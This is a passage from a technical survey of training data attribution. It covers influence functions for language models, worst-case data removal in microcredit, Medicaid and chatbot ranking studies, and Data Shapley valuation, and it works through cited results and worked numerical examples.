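| Same | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
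| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the error that remains comes from the linear approximation. Each step adds a little error, so the total grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the sample's use and the end of training. For samples used in the last few steps, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect at all the learning rates. Deng and colleagues replayed the same run, so random differences between runs cannot explain the low correlations. The higher correlations for language models come from continued training of existing models with small steps, and may not carry over to training from scratch.

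### Scaling the formula to language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its training samples are documents or passages. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores curvature between layers. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss at its output. The K-FAC part of the method assumes that these vectors are statistically independent, in which case the layer's curvature matrix factors into two small matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would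 have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have fewer than 18 million between them. The E refers to a correction that uses another pass through the data to measure the curvature along the directions that the factors identify. The method also replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adds damping.

Grosse and colleagues could not check the influence estimates for their largest models by retraining, so they read the highest-scoring passages instead. For smaller models, these passages mostly shared words with the query, while for larger models they were more often related to it by theme. Even for large models, reversing the order of the key phrases in a passage could reduce its influence to nearly zero.

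Factual questions allow a more definite check, because one can see whether a high-scoring document states the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2025) did this for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents supporting the fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55% of cases. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another estimator, TrackStar. It was worse at finding passages that state a fact than BM25, an old search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and uses no information about the model. But the passages TrackStar chose had more effect on the model's prediction when the model was trained further on them,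 so a passage that states a fact need not be one that makes the model produce it.

### Removing a property and retraining

None of these studies established which training text the model had learned from, but Sindlinger and colleagues did so by removing text. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. A good estimator should give the removed sentences high scores for these items.

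The models had the GPT-2 architecture, and the training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Sindlinger and colleagues tested four grammatical properties with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars" against "There are all cars")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore")
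- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself")

They compared three estimators. GradSim measures the similarity of gradients without accounting for curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from products of the gradients and reduces the weight of directions that dominate the queries. The third estimator was K-FAC, without the extra correction that hardly improved the results in a separate test. Each estimator ranked about 5 million training sentences by how much higher each one scored for the correct sentence of a pair than for the incorrect one. The last three columns of the table show the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

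| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

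K-FAC was the best influence estimate on all four, but its results ranged from 85.5% to 30.3%. BM25 reached 100% for reflexive pronouns, equalled K-FAC for questions and did worse on the other two. The sentences in a reflexive pronoun pair differ only in the pronoun, and Sindlinger and colleagues had removed sentences by searching for the pronouns, so a method that matches words, as BM25 does, was almost certain to do well there.

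Many of the high-scoring sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" to a masculine word. Sentences with only a negation, or only a word such as "anymore", could also help with "I'm not playing anymore". However, 96% of the retrieved sentences with a reflexive pronoun had the same one as the query, which means much of the match was between individual words.

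The percentages also depend on whether the evaluation corrects for sentence length, since longer sentences tend to get lower total probabilities. Applying this correction when deciding which pairs the models got right raised K-FAC's result for reflexives from 30.3% to 46.2%. It lowered the result for "anymore" and similar words from 50.9% to 27.5%, but only eight of those pairs were left. The order of the three estimators stayed the same. A bigger practical limitation is that the ranking requires both a correct and an incorrect sentence, while someone investigating a real output often has just one text. For these two properties, ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer of the removed sentences.

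### Facts were harder

For facts such as the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences, which were those that mentioned both entities or mentioned only one that was not too common. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in three phrasings. A model trained on Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that had at least ten supporting sentences in the corpus. A second model, trained without the supporting sentences, still knew 17.3%.

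The full model got 261 of the facts right that the filtered model got wrong, and the reverse was true of another 158. Sindlinger and colleagues explain those 158 by competition between answers, since a model trained without "Warsaw" is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model on each dataset, so ordinary differences between runs may account for part of both numbers.

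On the 261 facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both entities. The best result on the other corpus was 35%. This is far better than chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia corpus. TrackStar did best here, slightly ahead of K-FAC, and BM25 did worse than both.

About 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities. Some of these may have taught the model that an answer is common, but others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." All three estimators scale every gradient to the same length, which increases the weight of a single name in a very short text. The scaling is meant to stop samples with unusually large gradients from dominating every ranking, so removing it would probably cause that problem instead.

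Sindlinger and colleagues removed hundreds of thousands of sentences at a time, so their experiment tests whether estimators find the right kind of sentence. It does not show that any of the ten highest-scoring sentences made a difference on its own.

### Agreement between methods

Estimators that measure the same thing should rank training examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate models that turn texts into vectors, or shared words. Rankings from different groups had little in common, and this hardly depended on the model. Even within the gradient group, full rankings by gradient similarity and by influence functions had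 a negligible correlation.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same group, such as gradient similarity and influence functions. They conclude that methods with uncorrelated rankings may still serve as substitutes for each other. But the test is lenient because it fits a weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked all documents in reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. To use one method in place of another, an analyst would need to know the weight's sign in advance.

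Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to explain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the loss on one test output mixes the behaviour of interest with everything else in the text. They instead measure influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as malice, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. One of their models gave violent advice about revenge in a text that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The standard influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version pointed to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

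That comparison used a single query. But Kowal and colleagues also retrained models after filtering four datasets. On all four, filtering with the concept version changed the models' malice more than filtering with the standard one. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, even though both versions used the same model, training data and approximate Hessian. The concept version took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 samples, and the standard one took 1,161. A much simpler method, which checks how strongly a training text activates the concept, took 57 seconds. It did best on a set of real conversations but sometimes failed entirely when the harmful training data were on a different subject from the test questions.

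### What a high score supports

A high influence score applies only to the estimator, trained model and output used to compute it. It means that the sample's gradient, after any correction for curvature, points in a direction that affects that output more than the directions of most other samples' gradients do. A high score is a good reason to inspect the sample.

An analyst can say that a prediction depends on a sample only after retraining without it enough times to distinguish the change from the variation between runs. Claiming that the model learned a fact from a certain document requires more evidence, because the model may do as well without that document. A low score does not show that a sample is harmless to remove. A copy of the sample may be masking its influence, or the sample may affect the spread of the results more than their average.

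Unequal scores are also weak evidence of unequal influence, because a noisy estimator would give samples different scores even if they all had the same influence. Evidence against equal influence has to come from effects that persist across runs, or from models such as linear regression, where influence can be computed exactly.

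## When removing a few samples reverses a conclusion

Deleting samples one at a time can fail to show that a conclusion depends on several of them together, as with the two copies of the point at x = 20. An analyst has to consider deleting groups of samples to find out whether a conclusion depends on a few of them.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) measures the most that dropping a small group of samples can change a result. The analyst picks a quantity, such as a regression coefficient, and a fraction α of the data, such as 0.1%. The Maximum Influence Perturbation is the largest change in that quantity, in a chosen direction, from dropping at most that fraction of the samples. The samples whose removal produces this change form the most influential set.

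The quantity an analyst tracks when removing samples depends on the conclusion being tested. The analyst tracks the coefficient to see whether an effect could change sign. A result is statistically significant at the usual level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so the analyst tracks the end of the interval nearer to zero to see whether the result could lose significance. If the other end also crosses zero, the result has become significant in the opposite direction.

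### Searching without trying every group

Taken literally, the definition requires refitting the model once for each possible group of dropped samples. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 samples out of 400, and trying them all at one second per fit would take 33 years. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) count more than 10⁵⁴ ways to drop 0.1% of a dataset of 16,560 households.

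Broderick and colleagues avoid the search by fitting the model once and using the influence function to estimate how much removing each sample would change the quantity. They sort these estimates and add up the largest ones, as many as α allows. If the total exceeds the change needed to reverse the conclusion, they refit the model without those samples to check.

If refitting the model without the selected group reverses the conclusion, this proves that removing those samples is enough to reverse it, even if the scores used to select them were inaccurate. A refit that leaves the conclusion unchanged does not rule out a reversal from removing another group of the same size.

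### Microcredit, Medicaid and cash transfers

Broderick and colleagues applied this to seven randomized trials of microcredit, in which researchers gave randomly chosen people or communities better access to small loans. In the largest trial, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, the estimated effect of access on business profit was −4.55 dollars every two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, and removing it changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant benefit. Removing 14 other households instead gave −10.96, a significant loss.

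The table shows how many households Broderick and colleagues had to drop in each trial.

| Trial | Effect on profit (standard error) | To change the sign | To make it significant | To get a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.53 (19.78) | 14 (1.17%) | 1 (0.08%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.29 (7.89) | 1 (0.03%) | 45 (1.45%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.72 (11.83) | 6 (0.09%) | 1 (0.01%) | 32 (0.47%) |
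| Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 2 (0.21%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.54 (11.40) | 11 (0.20%) | 2 (0.04%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.56 (78.13) | 9 (0.81%) | 4 (0.36%) | 58 (5.21%) |

None of the seven estimates was significant, so their signs were already unreliable and the sign changes matter little. The Mexican household was also extreme. Removing it cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so that one household accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error. The results that became significant in the opposite direction are harder to dismiss. Broderick and colleagues also fitted a model designed for such uneven profits to all seven trials together, and dropping 0.21% of the households still reversed the sign of its estimated average effect on positive profits.

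Statistically significant results can also be fragile. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Among about 23,000 survey respondents, winning the lottery raised the share who said their health was not poor by 2.9 percentage points, an estimate nearly six standard errors from zero. Dropping 156 respondents (0.67%) changed the estimate's sign, and dropping 224 (0.96%) produced a significant result in the opposite direction. The outcome is a yes-or-no answer, so no respondent could have an extreme value, although survey weights made some answers count more than others.

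Some other results were harder to reverse. Using data from a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, Broderick and colleagues had to drop 697 observations (6.63%) to change the sign of the estimated effect on poor households' consumption in the last period. But the estimated effect on their ineligible neighbours lost its significance after they dropped only three observations. The original researchers had already removed neighbours with very high consumption, so trimming outliers had not eliminated this sensitivity.

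### Why a large iid sample can be fragile

Broderick and colleagues explain these differences with three quantities. The signal is the change that would reverse the conclusion. The noise is roughly the standard error multiplied by √n, and unlike the standard error it does not shrink as the sample grows. The shape is the total of the largest scores, as many as α allows, divided by the noise. According to the scores, dropping a fraction α can reverse the conclusion if

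signal / noise ≤ shape

For α = 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it cannot exceed 0.1. It varies fairly little between common distributions, so whether a result is fragile depends mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio.

A significance test uses the same ratio but compares it with 1.96/√n. That threshold falls toward zero as n grows, while the shape approaches a positive number. A large study can therefore find a tiny effect with great confidence even when removing less than 1% of its data would reverse the conclusion.

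Suppose we draw a million numbers independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1, and ask whether the mean is positive. The standard error is 0.001, so the sample average is typically ten standard errors above zero. The 3,300 largest numbers average about 3, so they contribute about 0.01 to the sample average. Removing this 0.33% of the data brings the sample average down to about zero.

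These numbers are exactly iid, the model is correct and every number has the same weight. None of the 3,300 is an outlier, since one draw in 300 is that large, and removing any one of them moves the average by only about 0.000003. So a fragile conclusion is not evidence that the data violate the iid assumption. Random sampling does protect against random loss. If 3,300 of the numbers went missing at random, the average would typically move by only 0.00006.

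Broderick and colleagues found the same in simulated regressions with 5,000 samples and a correct model. When the errors were large compared with the spread of the inputs, dropping less than 1% of the samples was enough to reverse the slope. They also note that in a large enough sample, dropping any fixed fraction can turn an insignificant result into a significant one, because an insignificant estimate lies within two standard errors of zero and standard errors shrink as the sample grows.

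### Effects that do not add up

Adding up scores assumes that removing one sample does not change the effect of removing another. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula that shows why this fails. For a line through the origin,

fall in slope = (sum of x × error over the removed samples) / (sum of x² over the remaining samples)

where the errors come from the fit to all the data. The top of the fraction adds up sample by sample. The bottom shrinks with each removal, which magnifies the effect of everything on top.

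For example, suppose four points lie on the line y = −x, at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, and we add two more at x = 10. The table shows how the slope changes for two choices of the added pair.

| Added pair | Removing the first | Removing the second | Sum of the two | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | −0.087 | −0.087 | −0.173 | −1.905 |
| (10, 10) and (10, −10) | −0.952 | +0.866 | −0.087 | −0.952 |

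In the first row, each point hides the other's influence, which statisticians call masking. Removing one point reduces the sum of x² from 210 to 110. Removing the second reduces it to 10 and changes the slope from 0.818 to −1. Removing both points together changes the slope by 11 times the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

The two points in the second pair affect the slope in opposite directions. Removing (10, −10) alone raises the slope by 0.866, but once (10, 10) is gone, all the remaining points lie on y = −x, so removing (10, −10) doesn't change the slope.

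Masking can make the sum of two such neighbouring outliers' separate effects an arbitrarily small fraction of their joint effect. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that as the two outliers move farther out together, the sum goes to zero while the joint effect approaches a fixed value, which is 2 for the four points here.

### Tests of the approximations

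Huang and colleagues tested whether the available methods could find a group of at most 1% of the samples whose removal would reverse the sign of a regression slope, in datasets where such a group existed. Their first dataset had 1,000 ordinary points with a slope near −1 and a single point at x = y = 1,000,000, which pulled the slope to nearly +1. Broderick and colleagues' method selected an ordinary point to drop because the outlier's score was close to zero, for the same reason that the influence function underestimated the point at x = 20.

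Calculating each sample's removal effect exactly solved that case but not the next one. The 1,000 ordinary points again had a slope near −1, but ten outliers far to the right raised the overall slope to 0.52. Ranking points by either the estimated scores or the exact single effects selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing them left the slope positive. Both methods also failed when the ordinary points had almost no spread in x, so that the outliers alone determined the slope.

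The same failures occurred in real data. In measurements of 65,539 mouse brain cells, dropping 172 cells reversed the association between the activity of two genes. Both additive methods missed this even though they were allowed to drop over 600 cells. They also failed on house price data, where 3 of 340 houses determined whether a larger pool was associated with a higher price. Huang and colleagues had thinned this data so that three houses made up about 1% of it. They recommend drawing a scatter plot, which shows the outliers in such cases.

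Only greedy removal with exact effects passed every test. It drops the most influential sample, refits the model, recalculates all the effects and repeats. With 75,000 samples and 50 variables, this took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the sum of scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives conditions under which greedy removal finds the best pair even though the two samples' effects partly cancel.

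Greedy removal can still miss the most influential group because it never puts a removed sample back. Konrad and Kuschnig give a five-point example in which the most influential single point is not among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most. Greedy removal drops that point first, so it cannot find those three.

They also show how to find the best group exactly when the quantity is one regression coefficient. The algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible change and gives each sample the score

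x × error + guess × x²

The second term raises the scores of samples with a large x², since removing them shrinks the denominator. The algorithm takes the k samples with the highest scores, calculates the change that removing them would cause, and uses that change as the next guess. The group usually stops changing after a few rounds, and it is then the best group of k samples. The result is exact only if the adjustments for other variables stay fixed when samples are removed.

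For more complicated models, analysts still rely on approximations, which can fail. When Broderick and colleagues tried to reduce an estimate of how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries, removing the samples their method chose increased the estimate instead.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, receive answers from two language models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each language model a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one beats the other.

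*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted Broderick and colleagues' method to language model rankings. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression, so improbable results like these affect the scores most.

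The table shows how many votes or games were removed to swap first and second place in several datasets. Huang and colleagues confirmed every swap by recalculating the ranking, but removing fewer may also be enough.

| Dataset | Judge | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
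| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, so its leaders may be farther apart, and rankings are most sensitive where scores are close. The two leaders in Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model with almost equal scores, and a ranking has to put one of them first. The swap is good evidence that the votes don't establish which is better, but weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

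Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

### Is the worst case a fair test?

There are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 of 16,561 households, so a sceptic would expect that removing at least one of these groups would overturn almost any noisy estimate. Data also go missing for ordinary reasons, not because someone picks the households whose removal would most weaken the conclusion.

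Some results survive the worst-case removal, as the effect of cash on poor households did. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, least squares is stable when any group that is very small relative to the sample is removed. This is consistent with the million draws, where removing the ten largest would lower the average by only about 0.00005. Conclusions are at risk when the removed group is a fixed share of the data, or when the values are as uneven as the Mexican profits.

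Missing data are often not random. If the households with the highest profits are the ones that refuse to answer, the missing samples are the ones that matter most. In *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) call the assumption that present and future samples are iid from the same population "always false", and ask whether small departures from it could change a conclusion. In a comparison of gene activity in healthy and diseased cells, they could flip hundreds of results by dropping one cell out of more than 1,000. With thousands of genes in the analysis, many results will lie close to a threshold. Broderick and colleagues advise more caution about applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, but they don't advise discarding them.

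The check can also expose results that researchers obtained by trying many analyses until one was significant. *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation and P-hacking* (2021) points out that such estimates tend to lie just past the significance threshold, however large the dataset. Their signal-to-noise ratio therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, and eventually dropping any fixed fraction of the samples can reverse them. If the scores are normally distributed, dropping 1% of them can do this once there are more than about 5,400 samples.

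*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a significance test for whether the most influential set in a linear regression has more influence than expected by chance. The test sets aside that set, divides the remaining data into blocks, and finds the largest influence in each block. It uses these maxima to estimate the distribution of the largest influence under ordinary sampling, then calculates how often that influence would reach the observed value.

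The appropriate distribution for the test depends on the data. For a group of fixed size, heavy-tailed inputs or errors make very large influences fairly common, even in iid samples. Very large influences are much rarer if the group grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks toward zero. An influence too large to be plausible under iid sampling may come from a recording error or a different population. If the test finds nothing unusual, the conclusion may still depend on a handful of samples, but iid sampling is enough to explain why.

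## Shapley values and the shape of the data

Leave-one-out retraining can miss the influence of a sample that has a copy in the training set, as with the duplicated point at x = 20. But some smaller subsets lack the copy, and adding the sample to one of those can make a large difference. Averaging the sample's effect over many subsets takes those cases into account.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. Owners 1 and 2 hold the same data, from A and B, and owner 3 holds data from C. A model is correct on the sources in its training data and wrong on the others. Removing owner 1 or owner 2 alone from the full dataset doesn't change the accuracy, while removing owner 3 lowers it from 1 to 2/3. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0, 0 and 1/3,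 although the first two owners hold the data behind two thirds of the correct answers.

The table shows what owner 1 adds to each subset of the other two.

| Owners already present | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a reward among cooperating players, averages the gains within each subset size and then averages over the sizes:

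value of sample i = (1/n) × sum over k = 0, …, n − 1 of (average gain from adding i to k of the other samples)

Owner 1's averages are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the value is 1/3. Owner 2 has the same value, and so does owner 3, who adds 1/3 to every subset.

### What the axioms single out

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

- A sample that never changes performance gets a value of zero.
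- Two samples that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- If performance is a sum of several scores, a sample's value is the sum of its values for each score.
- The values add up to the total gain in performance from using all the data.

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) shows that the first three conditions don't determine the formula up to a constant, contrary to a claim in *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019). Many other ways of weighting the subset sizes also meet these three conditions, including leave-one-out, which puts all the weight on the largest size. Leave-one-out fails only the fourth condition, since its scores in the example add up to 1/3 instead of 1.

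Kwon and Zou consider the fourth condition inessential in machine learning, because multiplying every value by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. That is reasonable for finding bad data, but without it the remaining conditions give no reason to prefer Shapley's weights. The fourth condition is also hard to give up when the values are used to divide a payment.

None of the four conditions refers to how the data were collected, and Ghorbani and Zou state that they make no distributional assumptions, including iid. As with leave-one-out influence, iid samples have the same expected value before the draw if training ignores their order, but their values after the draw can differ greatly. Kwon and Zou assume iid samples throughout their theory and still rank them by value.

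### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied the formula to training data and called the method Data Shapley. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed the same idea in parallel in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Both divide model performance instead of a reward. V(S) is the performance on held-out examples of a model trained on the subset S. A dataset of n samples has 2ⁿ subsets, so training a model on every subset would take more than a billion runs for even 30 samples.

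Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. They add the training samples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and credit the change in performance to the new sample. In a random order, a sample is equally likely to come after 0, 1, …, or n − 1 others, so its average credit over many orders approaches its Shapley value. Late additions change performance little, so once performance comes within a tolerance of its level on the full dataset, the algorithm skips the rest of the order and gives the remaining samples zero credit. A faster version for models trained by gradient descent takes one gradient step per sample instead of retraining, so each order requires only one pass through the data.

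The main test was finding wrong labels. The data for a spam filter had 600 wrong labels among 3,000 emails, and the data for each of two image classifiers had 100 among 1,000 images. Checking samples from the lowest Shapley value upward found the wrong labels fastest in all three cases. Leave-one-out did reasonably well for one image classifier, a logistic regression, but was about as good as random checking for the other two models. In a second test, on predicting cancer from the records of 1,000 patients, removing the patients with the lowest values made predictions more accurate.

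Shapley values can also help when the training data come from a different distribution than the data the model will be used on. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions with an image search engine and used 400 expert photographs to compute the value of each picture. After they deleted the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest by value, accuracy on other expert photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. In a similar experiment on recognizing gender from faces, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. All the images with negative values showed men, whom the training set over-represented. Part of these gains probably comes from the labelled target examples, which the original models had not used.

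Kwon and Zou's measurements help explain why leave-one-out does worse. They flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 samples and compared the average gains from correctly labelled and mislabelled samples at each subset size. The difference was clear in small subsets, but they could no longer tell the two groups apart in subsets of more than 150 samples, and leave-one-out uses only the largest subset. Their method, Beta Shapley, gives small subsets more weight than the Shapley value does. Putting all the weight on one intermediate size would give a subsampled influence.

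### Noise and cost

Averaging over subsets does not remove the randomness of training. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so neither ranking was useful. They recommend the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, and prove that, among values that meet the first three conditions, it tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before two samples with clearly different values can swap ranks.

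The number of training runs is an equally serious obstacle. *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) left Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm out of its full comparison because it took too long on the paper's datasets, even though the main model was a logistic regression.

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for nearest-neighbour models. These models classify an example by the labels of the training samples closest to it, so only the order of the distances matters, and sorting the samples replaces the search through subsets. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) computes exact values for N samples in time proportional to N log N and reports tests with up to 10 million samples. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) describes nearest neighbours as the only commonly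 used model with an efficient exact method. Researchers often substitute a nearest-neighbour model for a neural network, but the values then describe the substitute rather than the network. *Local Shapley* (2026) extends the idea to other models by considering only the training samples on which a given prediction depends.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing the credit for each step of a single run among the samples in the batch. They consider how the loss on a validation example would change if only some of those samples contributed to the step. In the first version, for very short steps, the contributions add up, so averaging over subsets makes no difference. A sample's Shapley value is then its own contribution, which equals TracIn's credit for that step. A second version includes interactions between samples and lowers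 a sample's value when the batch contains similar ones.

The first version adds almost nothing to training time, and the second roughly doubles it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used them on GPT-2 with about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection that its makers had already filtered. In the second version, about 16% of the texts had negative values. Removing them reduced the number of training steps needed to reach the same test loss by about 25%, which confirms that these texts as a group were slowing training down. The value of a single text is harder to interpret because it adds up the effects of separate steps, each starting from parameters that the whole dataset had produced.

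### What a value depends on

A sample's value depends on almost everything else in the calculation. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues valued training data for a mathematical text, general web pages helped at first, became harmful soon after, and ended up with a value near zero.

The choice of optimizer may also affect Shapley values. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated the values by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since Wang and Jia found just as little agreement between repeated runs of the same algorithm.

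Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models are exact, so estimation error cannot explain the effect of the validation set on them. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the inputs of the validation examples. The values moved toward zero, and fewer of them were positive. Near the boundary between two classes, even a little noise changes a validation example's nearest neighbours, and positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of the values, but it requires results from the clean validation set, which someone with only noisy data does not have.

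### Buying the most valuable samples

Researchers have found that training on the samples with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than training on randomly chosen ones. The example of the three data owners shows why. Suppose that each owner instead holds data from a different source. Their values are again 1/3 each, and any two of them reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the original version, owners 1 and 2 also reach 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 reach 1. A buyer who knows only the values cannot tell which version applies.

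Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any list of values and any two different subsets, two performance functions can produce those same values but favour different subsets. Real performance functions are less arbitrary. If a dataset mixes good and bad samples, and replacing a bad one with a good one never lowers performance, then picking the samples with the highest values is optimal. This fits Data Shapley's success on data with wrong labels.

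Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep a separate value for each validation example instead of averaging them. Their method, NASH, adds up the selected samples' values for each validation example and applies a function that rises ever more slowly, so increasing a total that is already high adds little to the score. In the original version of the three-owner example, owners 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for source A and 1/2 for source B, and owner 3 has a value of 1 for source C. Owners 1 and 2 together have totals of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, while owners 1 and 3 have totals of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both sets of totals add up to 2, but NASH scores the second pair higher because it covers all three sources. In their experiments, which included fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters, NASH consistently did better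 than selecting the samples with the highest Shapley values.

### Scoring samples without a model

Zhang and colleagues, whose remark about iid samples and equal influence began this discussion, also used Shapley's weights, but to compute a score that depends on the data alone. They wanted such a score partly because a few poisoned samples can affect many kinds of model. Their method, Shapley Homology, connects any two samples within a chosen radius of each other. The resulting graph consists of connected components, groups of samples linked to one another directly or through other samples. Topologists call the number of components the zeroth Betti number.

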